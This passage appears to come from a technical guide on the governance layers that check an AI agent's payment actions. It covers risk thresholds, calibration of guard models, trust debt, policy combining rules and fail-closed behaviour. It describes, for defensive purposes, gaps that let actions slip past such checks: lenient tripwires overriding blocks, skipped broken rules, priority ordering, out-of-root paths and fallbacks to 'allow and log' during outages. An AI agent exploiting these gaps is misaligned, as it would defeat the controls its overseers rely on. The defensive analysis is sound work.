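Lower thresholds would catch the action that fails completely on one dimension, but they would also catch many harmless ones. An action that scores 0.8 on all five dimensions has the same risk of 0.20, so the average cannot distinguish the two. Policies on Paths instead uses a formula that gives a combined score of 1 if any one policy returns 1.

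Taking the lowest score instead of the average would also expose the failure. ACGP's `hybrid` scorer can take the lowest of several scores within one dimension, but the result then goes into the same weighted average. A tripwire is more reliable because it overrides the score. ACGP runs tripwires and rule checks before it calculates any scores, so neither can use a condition like "block if tool safety is below 0.3". A tripwire has to test the underlying fact, such as a missing permission.

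### Boundary values and rounding

An action with a quality of 0.7 should have a risk of 0.30, which is exactly on a boundary in GT-1 and GT-4. Most programming languages store decimals in binary, however, and 0.7 has no exact binary form. In Python:

```
1 - 0.7            # gives 0.30000000000000004
1 - 0.7 <= 0.30    # gives False
```

A GT-1 agent then gets a `nudge` for an action that ACGP allows, and a GT-4 agent has to wait for a person when it should get only a `nudge`. The error sometimes leaves the decision unchanged, as when 1 − 0.8 comes out slightly below 0.20.

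ACGP's *Conformance* (2026) requires implementations to write scores to four decimal places, rounding halves away from zero. It does not say whether to round before comparing a score with a threshold, and the sample code in the main specification compares unrounded numbers. Rounding first corrects the case above but changes the result in others. For example, a risk of 0.30004 becomes 0.3000, so GT-1 allows an action that would otherwise get a `nudge`.

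The order of rounding and subtracting also matters. In one of ACGP's test vectors, the exact quality is 0.90875, which rounds to 0.9088. Subtracting the rounded figure from 1 gives the printed risk, 0.0912, but subtracting first and then rounding gives 0.0913. ACGP allows a difference of 0.0001 between scores, but at a boundary that difference can change the intervention.

A team can avoid the problem by rounding the quality score to four decimal places and then calculating in whole ten-thousandths. A quality score of 7,000 gives a risk of 10,000 − 7,000 = 3,000, which equals the threshold on any machine.

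### A new scoring model behind old thresholds

Language models often supply some of the scores, and when vendors update the models, the same payment can get a different score even though the thresholds haven't changed. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) measured this effect in language models that grade other systems' output. One new version was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than its predecessor, and another was 0.42 more lenient.

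Suppose the risk scores of routine payments follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.10. Shifts of that size would have these effects in GT-2:

| Scoring model | Mean risk | Routine payments scoring above 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 0.150 | 16% |
| New version, 0.45 standard deviations stricter | 0.195 | 29% |
| New version, 0.42 standard deviations more lenient | 0.108 | 8% |

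The policy file would look the same in all three cases. ACGP requires a new major version when a blueprint's thresholds change, but a vendor can replace the scoring model without changing its name. ACGP does require implementations to record the scoring model's identifier and version, so an auditor can at least find out when the model changed.

Before switching models, a team can use the new model to rescore a fixed set of past actions that people have already judged, then map the new scores onto the old scale. In the study, this correction raised one judge's F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, from 0.777 to 0.833 for selecting the top 30% of cases. It offered little improvement for another judge because the shift had not affected cases near the cut-off. A third judge gave 93% of cases the same score, so mapping could not separate those cases.

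Some classifiers depend on a model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a text inside the model. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) found that such classifiers failed abruptly when the embeddings drifted by 1–2%. The researchers added this drift artificially, but they expect real updates to be harder to handle. They recommend retraining the classifier whenever the model changes.

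Monitoring can detect unannounced shifts. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, compared recent scores with a reference sample and detected 86.8% of shifts, after about 40 observations on average. The test was fairly easy because the shifted data was mostly harmful prompts and the reference data mostly harmless ones. A small change in a vendor's model could be much harder to detect.

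### Deriving a threshold from costs

If a score is a real probability, a company can calculate where the threshold should be. Let *p* be the probability that a payment is fraudulent, *C_false* the cost of stopping a genuine payment and *C_miss* the cost of letting a fraudulent one through. Stopping the payment costs (1 − *p*) × *C_false* on average, and allowing it costs *p* × *C_miss*. Stopping is cheaper when:

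```
(1 − p) × C_false  <  p × C_miss
          C_false  <  p × (C_false + C_miss)
                p  >  C_false / (C_false + C_miss)  =  p*
```

Suppose that holding a genuine payment for review costs $30 in staff time and delay, and that money sent to a fraudster cannot be recovered. For the $30,000 invoice, *p\** is 30 / 30,030, or about 0.1%, so the company should review the payment if the chance of fraud is above about one in a thousand. For a $400 refund, *p\** is 30 / 430, or about 7%, so using one threshold for all payments would be wrong for most of them.

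The formula assumes that stopping a fraud costs nothing and always prevents the loss. In practice, a review takes time whether or not the payment is genuine, and reviewers miss some frauds. If they catch 80% of frauds, a $30 review is worthwhile when *p* × 0.8 × $30,000 is more than $30, which raises the threshold to 0.125%.

A refusal without review needs its own threshold. Suppose that blocking a genuine payment costs $500 in late fees and lost goodwill, while a review costs $30 and always reaches the right answer. If *p* is the probability that the payment is not genuine, blocking is cheaper than review only when (1 − *p*) × $500 is less than $30, so *p* must be above 94%. The layer should therefore allow the $30,000 payment when *p* is below 0.1%, block it when *p* is above 94%, and ask a person to review it otherwise.

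This formula needs a calibrated probability, which means that about 2% of the payments given a score of 2% are fraudulent. If a model gives 0.05% to a group of $30,000 payments of which 1% are fraudulent, the layer will allow them all, saving $30 per payment on review but losing an average of $300 to fraud. ACGP's risk score does not fit the formula because a risk of 0.31 means that the weighted quality fell 0.31 short of perfect, not that the payment has a 31% chance of being fraudulent.

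*Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) states that, among the actions that score below a threshold, the share that is harmful equals their average score plus their average calibration error. If the scores are perfectly calibrated and the threshold is 0.1%, at most 0.1% of the allowed actions are harmful. If the model underestimates the danger, the share can be far higher.

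Without calibrated scores, a company can still choose a threshold by testing candidates on past actions with known outcomes. For rare harms, this takes a lot of data. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of allowed payments are fraudulent, a team needs a random sample of about 3,000 such payments with no fraud among them. *NEXUS* (2026), a safety system for tool-using agents, used 63 cases to select its two intervention thresholds, 0.75 and 0.70. Even with no errors in 63 cases, the true error rate could still be nearly 5%.

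Some teams set the threshold by how many cases their reviewers can handle. *STARS* (2026), which scores the risk of an agent's use of a skill, compares its settings partly by how many dangerous cases appear in the top 10% of scores. Setting the threshold by capacity keeps the workload steady, but if the company always reviews the same share of cases, whether a payment gets reviewed depends on what else arrived that day.

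### Rare harms and false alarms

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when harmful actions are rare. Suppose that 10 of an agent's 10,000 actions are harmful, and that the detector catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless | about 200 | about 9,790 | 9,990 |

Only about one alert in 23 is genuine. Reviewing the alerts at ten minutes each takes about 35 hours. Perfect detection would add one genuine alert, while halving the false-alarm rate would remove about 100 false ones.

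Whether this is acceptable depends on the harm prevented. Preventing nine $30,000 frauds easily justifies 35 hours of work, but preventing nine formatting errors does not. Similarly, *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) argues that, with impersonation attacks, more false alarms may be acceptable for a phone call before a large transfer than for blocking ordinary calls. The paper also suggests limiting checks to high-value decisions, where attacks are more common. If 500 of the 10,000 actions are payments to new suppliers, and these include 8 of the 10 harmful actions, running the same detector on only those payments produces about 7 genuine alerts and 10 false ones. The other two harmful actions then need a different check.

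AUROC, the usual summary of a detector's quality, does not show this effect. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, and it does not change when harm becomes rarer. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 that raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one when attacks made up 2% of cases. The study estimates that if attacks made up 0.1% of cases, only 0.4% of the detector's alerts would be genuine. Another detector had a higher AUROC, 0.936, but its threshold was set to catch 80% of attacks and caught 68% on the test data.

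A detector's false-alarm rate also depends on the harmless cases used to test it. The study's detectors flagged difficult harmless cases more often than ordinary ones, so a vendor can report a lower rate by testing on easy cases. A buyer should ask which harmless cases the vendor used.

The probability of harm that a classifier's score represents also depends on the base rate. Suppose a classifier was trained on data in which half the actions were harmful, and it gives a payment a score of 0.9. In that data, the score means odds of 9 to 1 that the payment is harmful. In the example above, only 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, so the starting odds are 1 to 999 instead of 1 to 1. The corrected odds are 9 to 999, or a probability of about 0.9%. That is above the 0.1% threshold for the $30,000 invoice but well below the 7% threshold for the refund. The correction assumes that the proportion of harmful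 actions has changed since training, but not what harmful or harmless actions look like.

A company rarely knows its base rate, but it can estimate it from the share of actions flagged. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a sample labelled by people to measure a judge's error rates and then corrects its results. Applied to harmful actions, the calculation is:

```
base rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)
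          = (0.0209 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02)
          ≈ 0.001
```

When harm is rare, a small error in the false-alarm rate can change the estimate a lot. If the false-alarm rate is 1.9% instead of 2%, the same share of flagged actions implies a base rate of about 0.2%, twice the original estimate.

### How well calibrated are guard models?

Guard models are classifiers that label text or actions as safe or unsafe. Researchers usually measure their calibration with expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, they group predictions by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. An ECE of 0.10 means confidence and accuracy differ by 10 percentage points on average.

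Studies from 2025 and 2026 generally find that the raw scores are overconfident. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) cites earlier findings that judges express more confidence than their accuracy supports. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), four language models that moderated content had expected calibration errors between 0.125 and 0.198. Temperature scaling, a simple correction, reduced these to between 0.035 and 0.051.

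Accurate classifiers are not always well calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) ranks Qwen3Guard and WildGuard among the strongest classifiers it tested, but finds their confidence less reliable than that of LLaDA-Guard, which had the lowest average expected calibration error (0.0875).

Some scores leave no useful threshold to choose. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares a guard that outputs only a label with one that reasons first. The label-only guard had an expected calibration error of 4.3%, which temperature scaling reduced to 1.5%. The reasoning guard put 99.8% of its scores at 0 or 1, and with false alarms limited to 1%, it kept about a tenth of its ability to catch harmful cases. Its explanations may help a reviewer, but they don't make up for scores that can't be adjusted.

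Temperature scaling divides the model's raw output by a constant before it is converted to a probability. This moves overconfident probabilities towards 0.5 but never across it. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), which tests detectors for malicious instructions hidden in text, scaling roughly halved the ECE but changed no decisions at a threshold of 0.5, so the detectors wrongly flagged as many harmless inputs as before.

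Scaling can change decisions when the threshold is based on cost. A scaling constant of 2 raises a probability of 1% to about 9%. The threshold for the $400 refund is 7%, so the refund goes to review only if the score is scaled.

Scaling cannot fix a detector's failure to recognize an attack. *From Detection to Decision* (2026) found that one detector had assigned an average attack probability of about 1% to the attacks it missed. Scaling made these errors less extreme, but the detector still missed all of these attacks at a threshold of 0.5. Attacks made up 88.2% of the test data, so the study's overall calibration figures are a poor guide to a system where attacks are rare.

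A low ECE is therefore weak evidence for a threshold of 0.1%. As *Confidently Wrong* (2026) notes, ECE pools errors from the whole range of scores and doesn't reflect where they occur. For the invoice, errors among the lowest scores matter most. A team should check how many payments scored below 0.1% were fraudulent, which again requires thousands of cases.

### Thresholds on unfamiliar work

A threshold chosen on one kind of work can fail on another. A team should at least test it on cases that were not used to choose it. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) set the threshold of a text-similarity guardrail so that it flagged at most 3 of 192 legitimate replies, then counted the false alarms among 192 separate legitimate replies.

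Testing a threshold on fresh cases is not enough if they all resemble the old ones. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) studied image classifiers with a target of 5% false alarms. Two methods came close on new data from the same benchmark, with 5.1% and 6.0%, but their rates on a different benchmark were 19.5% and 17.4%. Both methods had calibrated their scores on one dataset, but this did not keep false alarms near 5% on the other. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) warns that curated test prompts can also differ substantially from the messages real users send.

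Agents' actions can be unfamiliar to a classifier trained on ordinary text. *Parallax* (2026) tested a security layer on 50 legitimate actions, such as writing files and sending emails. With every check switched on, the layer blocked 18 of them. A classifier trained to recognise malicious instructions was responsible for 14 of those blocks, each with a confidence of 1.00, so raising its threshold to 0.99 would not have prevented them. The default configuration, which skips the classifier for the types of action it often misjudges, blocked none of the 50.

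The accounts-payable team should therefore set its thresholds by running a log-only trial on its own invoices. It should repeat the trial when the work changes, for example when the company enters a new country or the agent starts to issue refunds.

### Trust debt

Scores cover one action at a time. An agent could propose a series of doubtful payments, each just good enough to get a `nudge` instead of a review. ACGP's trust debt adds up such decisions. By default, `ok` adds nothing, a flag adds 0.1 points, `nudge` 0.5, `escalate` 1, `block` 2 and `halt` 5. The total shrinks by 5% an hour:

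```
new debt = old debt × 0.95^(hours since the last evaluation) + points for this decision
```

At that rate, debt halves in about 13.5 hours. The thresholds are 3 for elevated monitoring, 6 for restricted mode and 10 for a review of the agent's tier. Elevated monitoring, unlike restricted mode, leaves decisions unchanged.

The timeline used earlier to examine `halt` shows the calculation:

| Time | Decision | Old debt after decay | Points added | New debt | Threshold passed |
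|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | `block` | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0000 | — |
| 10:30 | `block` | 1.9494 | 2.0 | 3.9494 | Elevated monitoring |
| 11:00 | `nudge` plus flag | 3.8494 | 0.6 | 4.4494 | — |
| 12:00 | `halt` | 4.2269 | 5.0 | 9.2269 | Restricted mode |
| 12:10 | `block` | 9.1483 | 2.0 | 11.1483 | Tier review |

Trust debt counts incidents and isn't adjusted for how much work the agent does. If points arrive at a steady rate, debt settles at roughly 20 times the points added per hour, so about 0.3 points an hour is enough to keep an agent in restricted mode. An agent that processes 1,000 invoices an hour and gets a `nudge` on 1% of them adds 5 points an hour and approaches a debt of 100. An agent that processes 10 an hour and gets a `nudge` on 10% of them approaches a debt of only 10, even though its problem rate is ten times higher. A company with busy agents should adjust the points to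 their volume.

The settings are easy to weaken or to copy wrongly. ACGP does not let a blueprint raise the debt thresholds to more than twice the baseline, but it sets no similar limit on the points or the rate of decay, so a child blueprint could set all the points to zero. The sample policy in ACGP's schema reference is too strict instead. Its debt shrinks by 5% every 24 hours rather than every hour, and restricted mode begins at a debt of 3. Two blocks in quick succession would keep an agent in that mode for more than five days, even if it did nothing else wrong.

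### Can an agent leave restricted mode?

ACGP is unclear about how many points to add when restricted mode changes a decision. Suppose the accounts-payable agent is in restricted mode and looks up a supplier's address. The layer would normally return `ok`, which adds no points, but restricted mode changes this to `escalate`, which normally adds 1. ACGP's *Trust Debt and Runtime Posture* bases the number of points on the "final primary intervention", which could mean the decision before or after restricted mode changed it.

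If the forced `escalate` adds a point, the agent's own work can keep it in restricted mode. For an agent that acts every *t* hours, the debt just before each new charge settles at:

```
q / (1 − q),  where q = 0.95^t
```

This is above 6 whenever *t* is less than 3.0 hours. If the layer tests the debt after adding the charge, the limit is 3.6 hours. An agent that acts more than about once every three hours would therefore never leave, however harmless its actions. An agent that acts every ten minutes would approach a debt of about 117. If the company then switched it off, the debt would take more than two days to fall below 6.

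The debt of 11.1 at the end of the timeline falls below 6 in about 12 hours if the forced `escalate` adds nothing to it and the agent causes no new problems.

The second reading makes more sense. ACGP's main specification calculates the charge first and changes the decision to `escalate` afterwards. Under the first reading, if a layer tests the debt after adding the charge, then near the threshold the charge would depend on whether restricted mode applies, which would itself depend on the charge.

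A sample record in the specification also partly supports the second reading. In it, a flagged action ends as `escalate` in restricted mode and adds 0.6 points. A `nudge` with a flag adds 0.6, whereas an `escalate` with a flag would add 1.1. The action's risk score does correspond to a `nudge` in its tier, but the record lists the original decision as `ok`, which with a flag should have added only 0.1.

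A buyer can settle the question for a particular product by raising an agent's debt to 8 in a test system, having the agent propose a harmless lookup, and checking how many points are added. If the lookup adds 0 points, the agent can work its way out of restricted mode. If it adds 1, a busy agent will stay in restricted mode until someone resets its debt.

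## Resolving checks that disagree, fail or cannot decide

The governance layer has to return one intervention even when its checks disagree or give no answer. One check may approve the $30,000 payment while another refuses it, and a third may time out because the supplier database is down.

The decision record should store a check's finding and the layer's response in separate fields. If the log contains only `decision=block`, the finance team cannot tell whether a payment was blocked because it broke a rule, which calls for an investigation, or because the database was down, which usually calls only for a retry.

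### What a check can find

| Outcome | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | The action complies with the rule | The supplier has been in the database for six years |
| Violated | The action breaks the rule | Someone added the supplier yesterday |
| Not applicable | The rule does not cover this action | The agent searches a mailbox |
| Undecided | The check works, but the answer depends on later events | The payment needs a ledger entry, which the agent has not posted yet |
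| Error | The check could not do its work | The supplier database does not respond |

An older standard for access control, OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017), makes a similar division. A policy returns Permit, Deny, NotApplicable or, if the evaluation fails, Indeterminate. ACAL, a newer draft from OASIS, keeps the same four decisions.

XACML also records what a failed policy could have returned. Indeterminate{P} means that it could only have permitted the action, Indeterminate{D} that it could only have denied it, and Indeterminate{DP} that it could have done either. A 2008 message on an OASIS mailing list credits Olav Bandmann with the idea of attaching a set of "potential results" to a failure. The layer can use this set to tell whether a failure matters. If a fraud rule denies the payment and a rule that could only have permitted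 it crashes, the layer can still safely refuse.

In XACML, the enforcement point determines how to handle a result other than Permit or Deny. A deny-biased enforcement point refuses anything except a Permit, and a permit-biased one allows anything except a Deny. The same Indeterminate result can therefore stop a payment in one company and release it in another.

### Verdicts that depend on the future

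XACML has no value for a rule that is still open because the agent hasn't finished. Researchers in runtime verification, which checks a running program against a formal rule, have studied this case. Andreas Bauer, Martin Leucker and Christian Schallhart define three verdicts in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (2011). For a rule φ and the steps so far, *u*:

```
verdict = true    if every continuation of u satisfies φ
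          false   if no continuation of u satisfies φ
          ?       otherwise
```

A verdict of `false` is final, like the irreparable violations in Schneider's safety properties. But `?` covers both a run in good order and a run with an obligation outstanding. In *Comparing LTL Semantics for Runtime Verification* (2010), the same researchers describe a four-valued version that splits `?` according to whether the run would comply if it ended now:

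| Latest step | "No payment above $25,000 without earlier approval" | "Every payment gets a ledger entry" |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the invoice | Presumably true | Presumably true |
| It pays $30,000 without approval | False | Presumably false |
| It posts the ledger entry | False | Presumably true |

With three truth values, the ledger rule would stay at `?` forever, because a missing entry could always be added later and a new payment could always go unrecorded. With four, the rule is "presumably false" while an entry is outstanding, and the layer can treat that value as a violation when the session closes.

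The layer should not block an action merely because a rule is undecided. Every payment briefly leaves the ledger rule at "presumably false", so blocking on that verdict would stop all payments. An error in a check needs different handling, because the agent's next step will not repair a database.

### One conflict under different combining rules

Suppose the $30,000 invoice matches a purchase order, which an insider could have created along with the fake supplier. Two rules apply:

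- **Finance rule:** allow payments that match a purchase order. It covers only this agent and has priority 50.
- **Company rule:** refuse payments to suppliers added in the past 30 days. It covers all agents and has priority 10.

A combining rule turns the checks' answers into one decision. Ramli, Nielson and Nielson list four standard rules in XACML: deny-overrides, permit-overrides, first-applicable and only-one-applicable. The XACML version published by ITU (2013), the UN's telecommunications agency, also includes deny-unless-permit. The table compares most of these with the rules in newer systems and includes the case where the supplier's age is missing. It assumes that the XACML policy marks the age as required and that the Rego policy allows by default.

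| System and combining rule | Supplier added yesterday | Supplier's age missing |
|---|---|---|
| XACML, deny-overrides | Deny | Indeterminate |
| XACML, first-applicable, finance rule first | Permit | Permit |
| XACML, first-applicable, company rule first | Deny | Indeterminate |
| XACML, only-one-applicable | Indeterminate | Indeterminate |
| XACML, deny-unless-permit | Permit | Permit |
| Microsoft's policy engine, deny overrides | Deny | Allow |
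| Microsoft's policy engine, highest priority (default) | Allow | Allow |
| Cedar | Deny | Allow |
| ACS with a Rego policy | Deny | Allow |
| ACGP, company rule as a `block` tripwire | Block | Block |

The names can mislead. Under deny-unless-permit, one Permit is enough to release the payment, although the name sounds strict. Under "deny overrides", XACML and Microsoft's engine give different answers only when the age is missing. Microsoft's engine treats a condition on a missing field as false, so the company rule does not match and produces no deny. Ramli and colleagues formalised XACML because its standard defines the semantics in English prose, which they say leads to misinterpretation.

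Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon, refuses by default, and any matching `forbid` overrides every `permit`. If a policy causes an error, however, Cedar skips it and reports the error alongside the decision. The two rules could be:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"pay_invoice", resource)
when { context.matches_order };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"pay_invoice", resource)
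when { context.supplier_age_days < 30 };
```

Without a supplier age, the `forbid` policy fails, Cedar skips it, and the `permit` policy releases the payment. Skipping has an advantage, since one faulty policy cannot refuse every request in the company. But it makes a broken prohibition disappear. The author can prevent this by testing for the field first:

```
when { !(context has supplier_age_days) || context.supplier_age_days < 30 }
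```

The host can also refuse any request for which Cedar reports an error. Teams that use Cedar under ACS should test this case, because a decision Cedar reached by skipping a policy may look like an ordinary `allow`.

ACS binds one policy to each interception point, so conflicts arise between rules in the same policy. Microsoft's tutorial policy, written in Rego, has one rule that denies emails to outside addresses and another that removes tracking tokens. An outside email containing a token matches both. When two such rules give the same variable different values, Rego produces an evaluation error, which ACS should turn into a `deny`. The email is not sent, but the log records a fault instead of a policy violation. If one rule returned `warn` for the $30,000 payment and another returned `escalate`, the same error would block the payment and no reviewer would see it. Rego's `else` keyword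 avoids the error by putting the rules in a fixed order.

### A parent's prohibition that priority defeats

By default, Microsoft's policy engine sorts rules by priority and applies the first match, which needs care. When a company divides its policies among folders, a rule in a subfolder cannot replace a `deny` rule of the same name in the parent folder. Microsoft calls this a security invariant.

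A subfolder can still add a rule with a new name. If the parent's `no-new-suppliers` rule denies a payment at priority 200, and a regional office adds a `regional-payments` rule that allows it at priority 300, the engine reaches the regional rule first and allows the payment. The same specification also says that a deny from any source blocks the action, but this is not true under first-match evaluation. A team that wants that guarantee should select deny-overrides and test it with two differently named rules.

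### When a tripwire weakens a decision

ACGP uses strictest-wins in some places but not between tripwires and scores. The decision algorithm in ACGP's evaluation document works like this:

```
if any tripwire fired:
    return the strictest tripwire decision
return the decision for the risk score
```

Suppose the accounts-payable team adds a tripwire that returns `nudge` for every payment above $10,000, with a reminder to attach the purchase order. The $30,000 payment has a risk score of 0.70, which would result in a `block` in every tier except GT-0. Because the tripwire fires, the algorithm returns `nudge` without checking the score. In active mode, if the nudge contains no changes and the team has chosen `acknowledge_and_proceed`, the agent acknowledges the reminder and pays, so the new tripwire allows a payment that the score would have blocked in those tiers.

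The surrounding text supports this reading. ACGP requires tripwire decisions to take precedence over threshold decisions, and applies strictest-wins only among tripwires. A separate strictest-wins rule covers rule checks and the score, but that step is marked "no tripwires fired" in the published sequence. A `nudge` tripwire may therefore also override a rule check that would have blocked the payment.

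Missing data can make this much worse. If the reminder has no trigger, it also fires on database searches and emails, because they have no `amount`. Every such action then gets at least a `nudge`, but even the highest risk score cannot produce a `block`.

The cure is to compare all the results:

```
return the strictest of:
    the tripwire decisions
    the rule-check decisions
    the decision for the risk score
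```

For a GT-2 agent and a risk score of 0.70, the two methods give:

| Tripwire that fires | Published algorithm | Strictest wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | `block` | `block` |
| `nudge` | `nudge` | `block` |
| `escalate` | `escalate` | `block` |
| `block` | `block` | `block` |
| `halt` | `halt` | `halt` |

Under strictest-wins, adding a check can never make the result more lenient. The rule adds little delay, because the layer can skip scoring after a `block` or `halt`, when no score could lead to a stricter result. The `escalate` row is more debatable. A company may want a person to have the final word on new suppliers even when the score is bad, but it should choose that deliberately.

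An implementer who adopts strictest-wins departs from the published algorithm. A policy author can keep to the algorithm and still get most of the benefit by writing mild interventions as rule checks, which do combine with the score. But ACGP's table of failures does not cover a rule check that cannot be evaluated, so the effect of a missing supplier age is unclear. The author can cover that case with a tripwire on `pay_invoice` that returns `block` when `meta.supplier_age_days < 0`. No real supplier has a negative age, so the tripwire fires only when the value is missing or wrong.

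### When a score is missing

ACGP gives each of its five quality dimensions a status, so that a broken scorer doesn't look like a bad action:

| Status | What happened | Score | Do other dimensions take over its weight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `evaluated` | The scorer worked normally | As scored | No |
| `degraded` | A declared fallback supplied the score | Fallback score | No |
| `unavailable` | The scorer or its data source was absent | Depends on the policy | Only where the policy allows it |
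| `error` | The scorer ran and failed, with no fallback | 0 | No |
| `failed_evidence_policy` | Required evidence was missing, so the scorer did not run | 0 | No |

The choice between these statuses can decide whether an action goes ahead. In one of ACGP's test vectors, the scorer for knowledge grounding is unavailable. Grounding has a weight of 0.20, and the other four dimensions contribute:

```
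0.90 × 0.25 + 0.94 × 0.20 + 0.91 × 0.20 + 0.88 × 0.15 = 0.727
```

The vector redistributes the missing weight, so quality is 0.727 / 0.80, or about 0.9088, and risk is 0.0912. If grounding had failed with a score of 0, quality would be 0.727 and risk 0.273.

| Tier | Weight redistributed (risk 0.0912) | Grounding counted as 0 (risk 0.273) |
|---|---|---|
| GT-0, GT-1 | `ok` | `ok` |
| GT-2, GT-3, GT-4 | `ok` | `nudge` |
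| GT-5 | `ok` | `escalate` |

Redistribution amounts to assuming that the missing dimension would have scored 0.9088, the average of the others. That is a poor guess for a fraudulent invoice, which may be clear, polite and well formatted but have no genuine documents behind it. Such an invoice gets a grounding score of 0 when the evidence check is working but is treated as if it scored 0.9088 when the document service is down, so a fraudster who could cause the outage would gain from it.

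When the grounding score is missing, a layer can calculate the full range of possible risk instead of guessing. If *g* is the unknown score, the risk is 0.273 − 0.20*g*, so it lies between 0.073 and 0.273. When both ends lead to the same intervention, the missing score makes no difference. In GT-2 the ends give `ok` and `nudge`, and the layer can choose `nudge`, the stricter of the two. Like XACML's extended Indeterminate, this method keeps track of which decisions were still possible.

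Counting a crashed permission check as 0 is also a weak safeguard, because under the default thresholds a zero on tool safety alone does not block an action or send it to a person. ACGP lets a policy withhold the final result when a scorer fails, and a payment agent should use that option for permission checks.

ACGP's examples handle these statuses inconsistently. The sample evaluation with the wrong quality score, discussed earlier, is meant to illustrate `failed_evidence_policy`, but redistributing the weight of grounding doesn't explain the printed score either, because that would give 0.9050. Another sample marks tool safety as `error` but scores it 0.92 instead of the required 0. ACGP also has no status for a dimension left unscored because a `halt` ended the evaluation, although the record must include all five dimensions.

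### What "fail closed" means in each system

Specifications agree on the phrase "fail closed" more than on what it requires:

| System | What happens when a check fails |
|---|---|
| ACS | `deny`, with a reason code that marks a runtime error |
| AEGIS | `ESCALATE` or `DENY` |
| BIAN's AGP | The action halts |
| ACGP tripwire | The tripwire's own intervention |

AEGIS lets one engine hold a payment for a person to review while another refuses it. BIAN's *Agent Governance Protocol* applies its rule to any missing or invalid artifact, such as an approval. In ACGP, a `nudge` tripwire that times out produces only a `nudge`, and the payment may go ahead.

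Microsoft's *ADR 0013* (2026), a design decision for its policy engine, argues for refusing actions when a check fails with an error. An attacker who can cause an error, for instance by sending malformed data or exhausting the engine's memory, could otherwise bypass every rule. Errors that let actions through are also easy to overlook, while refusals produce complaints. Microsoft decided against a setting that would make the engine fail open. The document accepts that a faulty pattern or a misconfigured service will stop legitimate work until someone fixes it, but gives no figures for how often this happens. The argument about complaints is strongest for faults that stop everything, since a fault that blocks one payment in a thousand could last for months.

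Microsoft's specification for the engine doesn't fully carry out this decision. One section requires a `deny` when the engine fails to communicate with an external policy service. Under another, the engine skips a service that returns an error, tries the next, and uses the default action if all of them fail. The default is `allow` unless the company changes it. The two sections might be compatible if one covers exceptions and the other covers errors returned as ordinary results, but then the outcome of an outage would depend on how a programmer wrote the connector.

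The specification has a similar gap for file paths. If an action's path lies outside the configured root folder, the engine must load no policies, as a protection against attackers who manipulate paths. The specification gives no default for that case, but the default for ordinary evaluation with no policy loaded is `allow`. An implementer who reused that default would let an attacker escape the rules by supplying a path outside the root folder.

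### The cost in availability

A checking layer that works 99.9% of the time is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If it fails closed, the agent can't make payments during those minutes, and if it fails open, payments go through unchecked.

Each service that an evaluation depends on makes it more likely to fail. If each evaluation needs five services, each available 99.9% of the time, about 0.5% of evaluations fail. A task with 40 governed actions then has about an 18% chance of at least one failure, assuming that failures are independent. Real outages cluster, so fewer tasks would be affected, but those that were might lose many actions at once.

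The cost formula for thresholds can also show when failing closed is worth the delay. But if an attacker can cause the failure, the usual fraud rate is the wrong figure to use, because the attacker will choose when to submit the invoice.

Tight time limits can cause checks to fail. ACGP's sample metrics show 95% of evaluations finishing within 67.8 milliseconds and 99% within 141.2. If a single tripwire had those response times and the default limit of 100 milliseconds, it would fire on between 1% and 5% of actions only because its check ran out of time. Teams should measure response times under load before setting the limit.

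ACGP has no core rule for a Governance Steward that is reachable but slow, and leaves that case to a preview extension, which has no effect on software that doesn't support it. The published limits on individual tripwires still apply, but a language model that takes ten minutes to score the payment could leave the agent waiting, so the team needs to set an overall time limit itself.

The record should show that a timeout caused the decision. GAP, a proposed authorization protocol in an IETF (2026) Internet-Draft, lists timeout as a separate decision alongside allow, deny and defer. *Agent Control Specification (ACS)* instead specifies `deny`, but it reserves reason codes that begin with `runtime_error:` for ACS's own failures. Policies must not use that prefix, so the finance team can count faults and violations separately.

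### Losing the governance service

When the Governance Steward is unreachable, the library attached to an ACGP agent can still run its local checks. A local tripwire can refuse a payment, and an action that needs only local checks can proceed. The problem is an action that needs remote scoring, for which ACGP's documents describe several fallbacks:

| Fallback | Effect on the $30,000 payment | Main weakness |
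|---|---|---|
| Deny | The layer refuses it | Genuine invoices also go unpaid |
| Escalate | It waits for a person | The approval system must still be working |
| Allow and log | It goes ahead | Cutting the connection gets a payment through |
| Cached decision | The library uses its cached policy, or refuses if it finds no answer | The policy or its data may be out of date |

ACGP's documents are inconsistent about which of these fallbacks a conforming product may use. A table in the core document sets `block` as the default for the Standard profile, the only profile open to conformance claims, and permits a change only to `halt` or `escalate`. It reserves `allow_and_log` for a development mode. But a later diagram in the same document includes `allow_and_log` and `cached_decision` as options under the Standard profile, and the conformance document includes a test for both. Allowing `halt`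 as a fallback also conflicts with the rule that only a tripwire can produce a halt. A buyer therefore can't infer a product's fallback from a claim of conformance and should ask which one it uses.

"Cached decision" also needs a definition, because it can mean two things. Running a stored copy of the policy on the current payment is reasonable for simple limits, but reusing an earlier answer is dangerous unless the invoice, payee and amount are all the same. A past `ok` for a $40 payment does not show that a $30,000 payment is acceptable.

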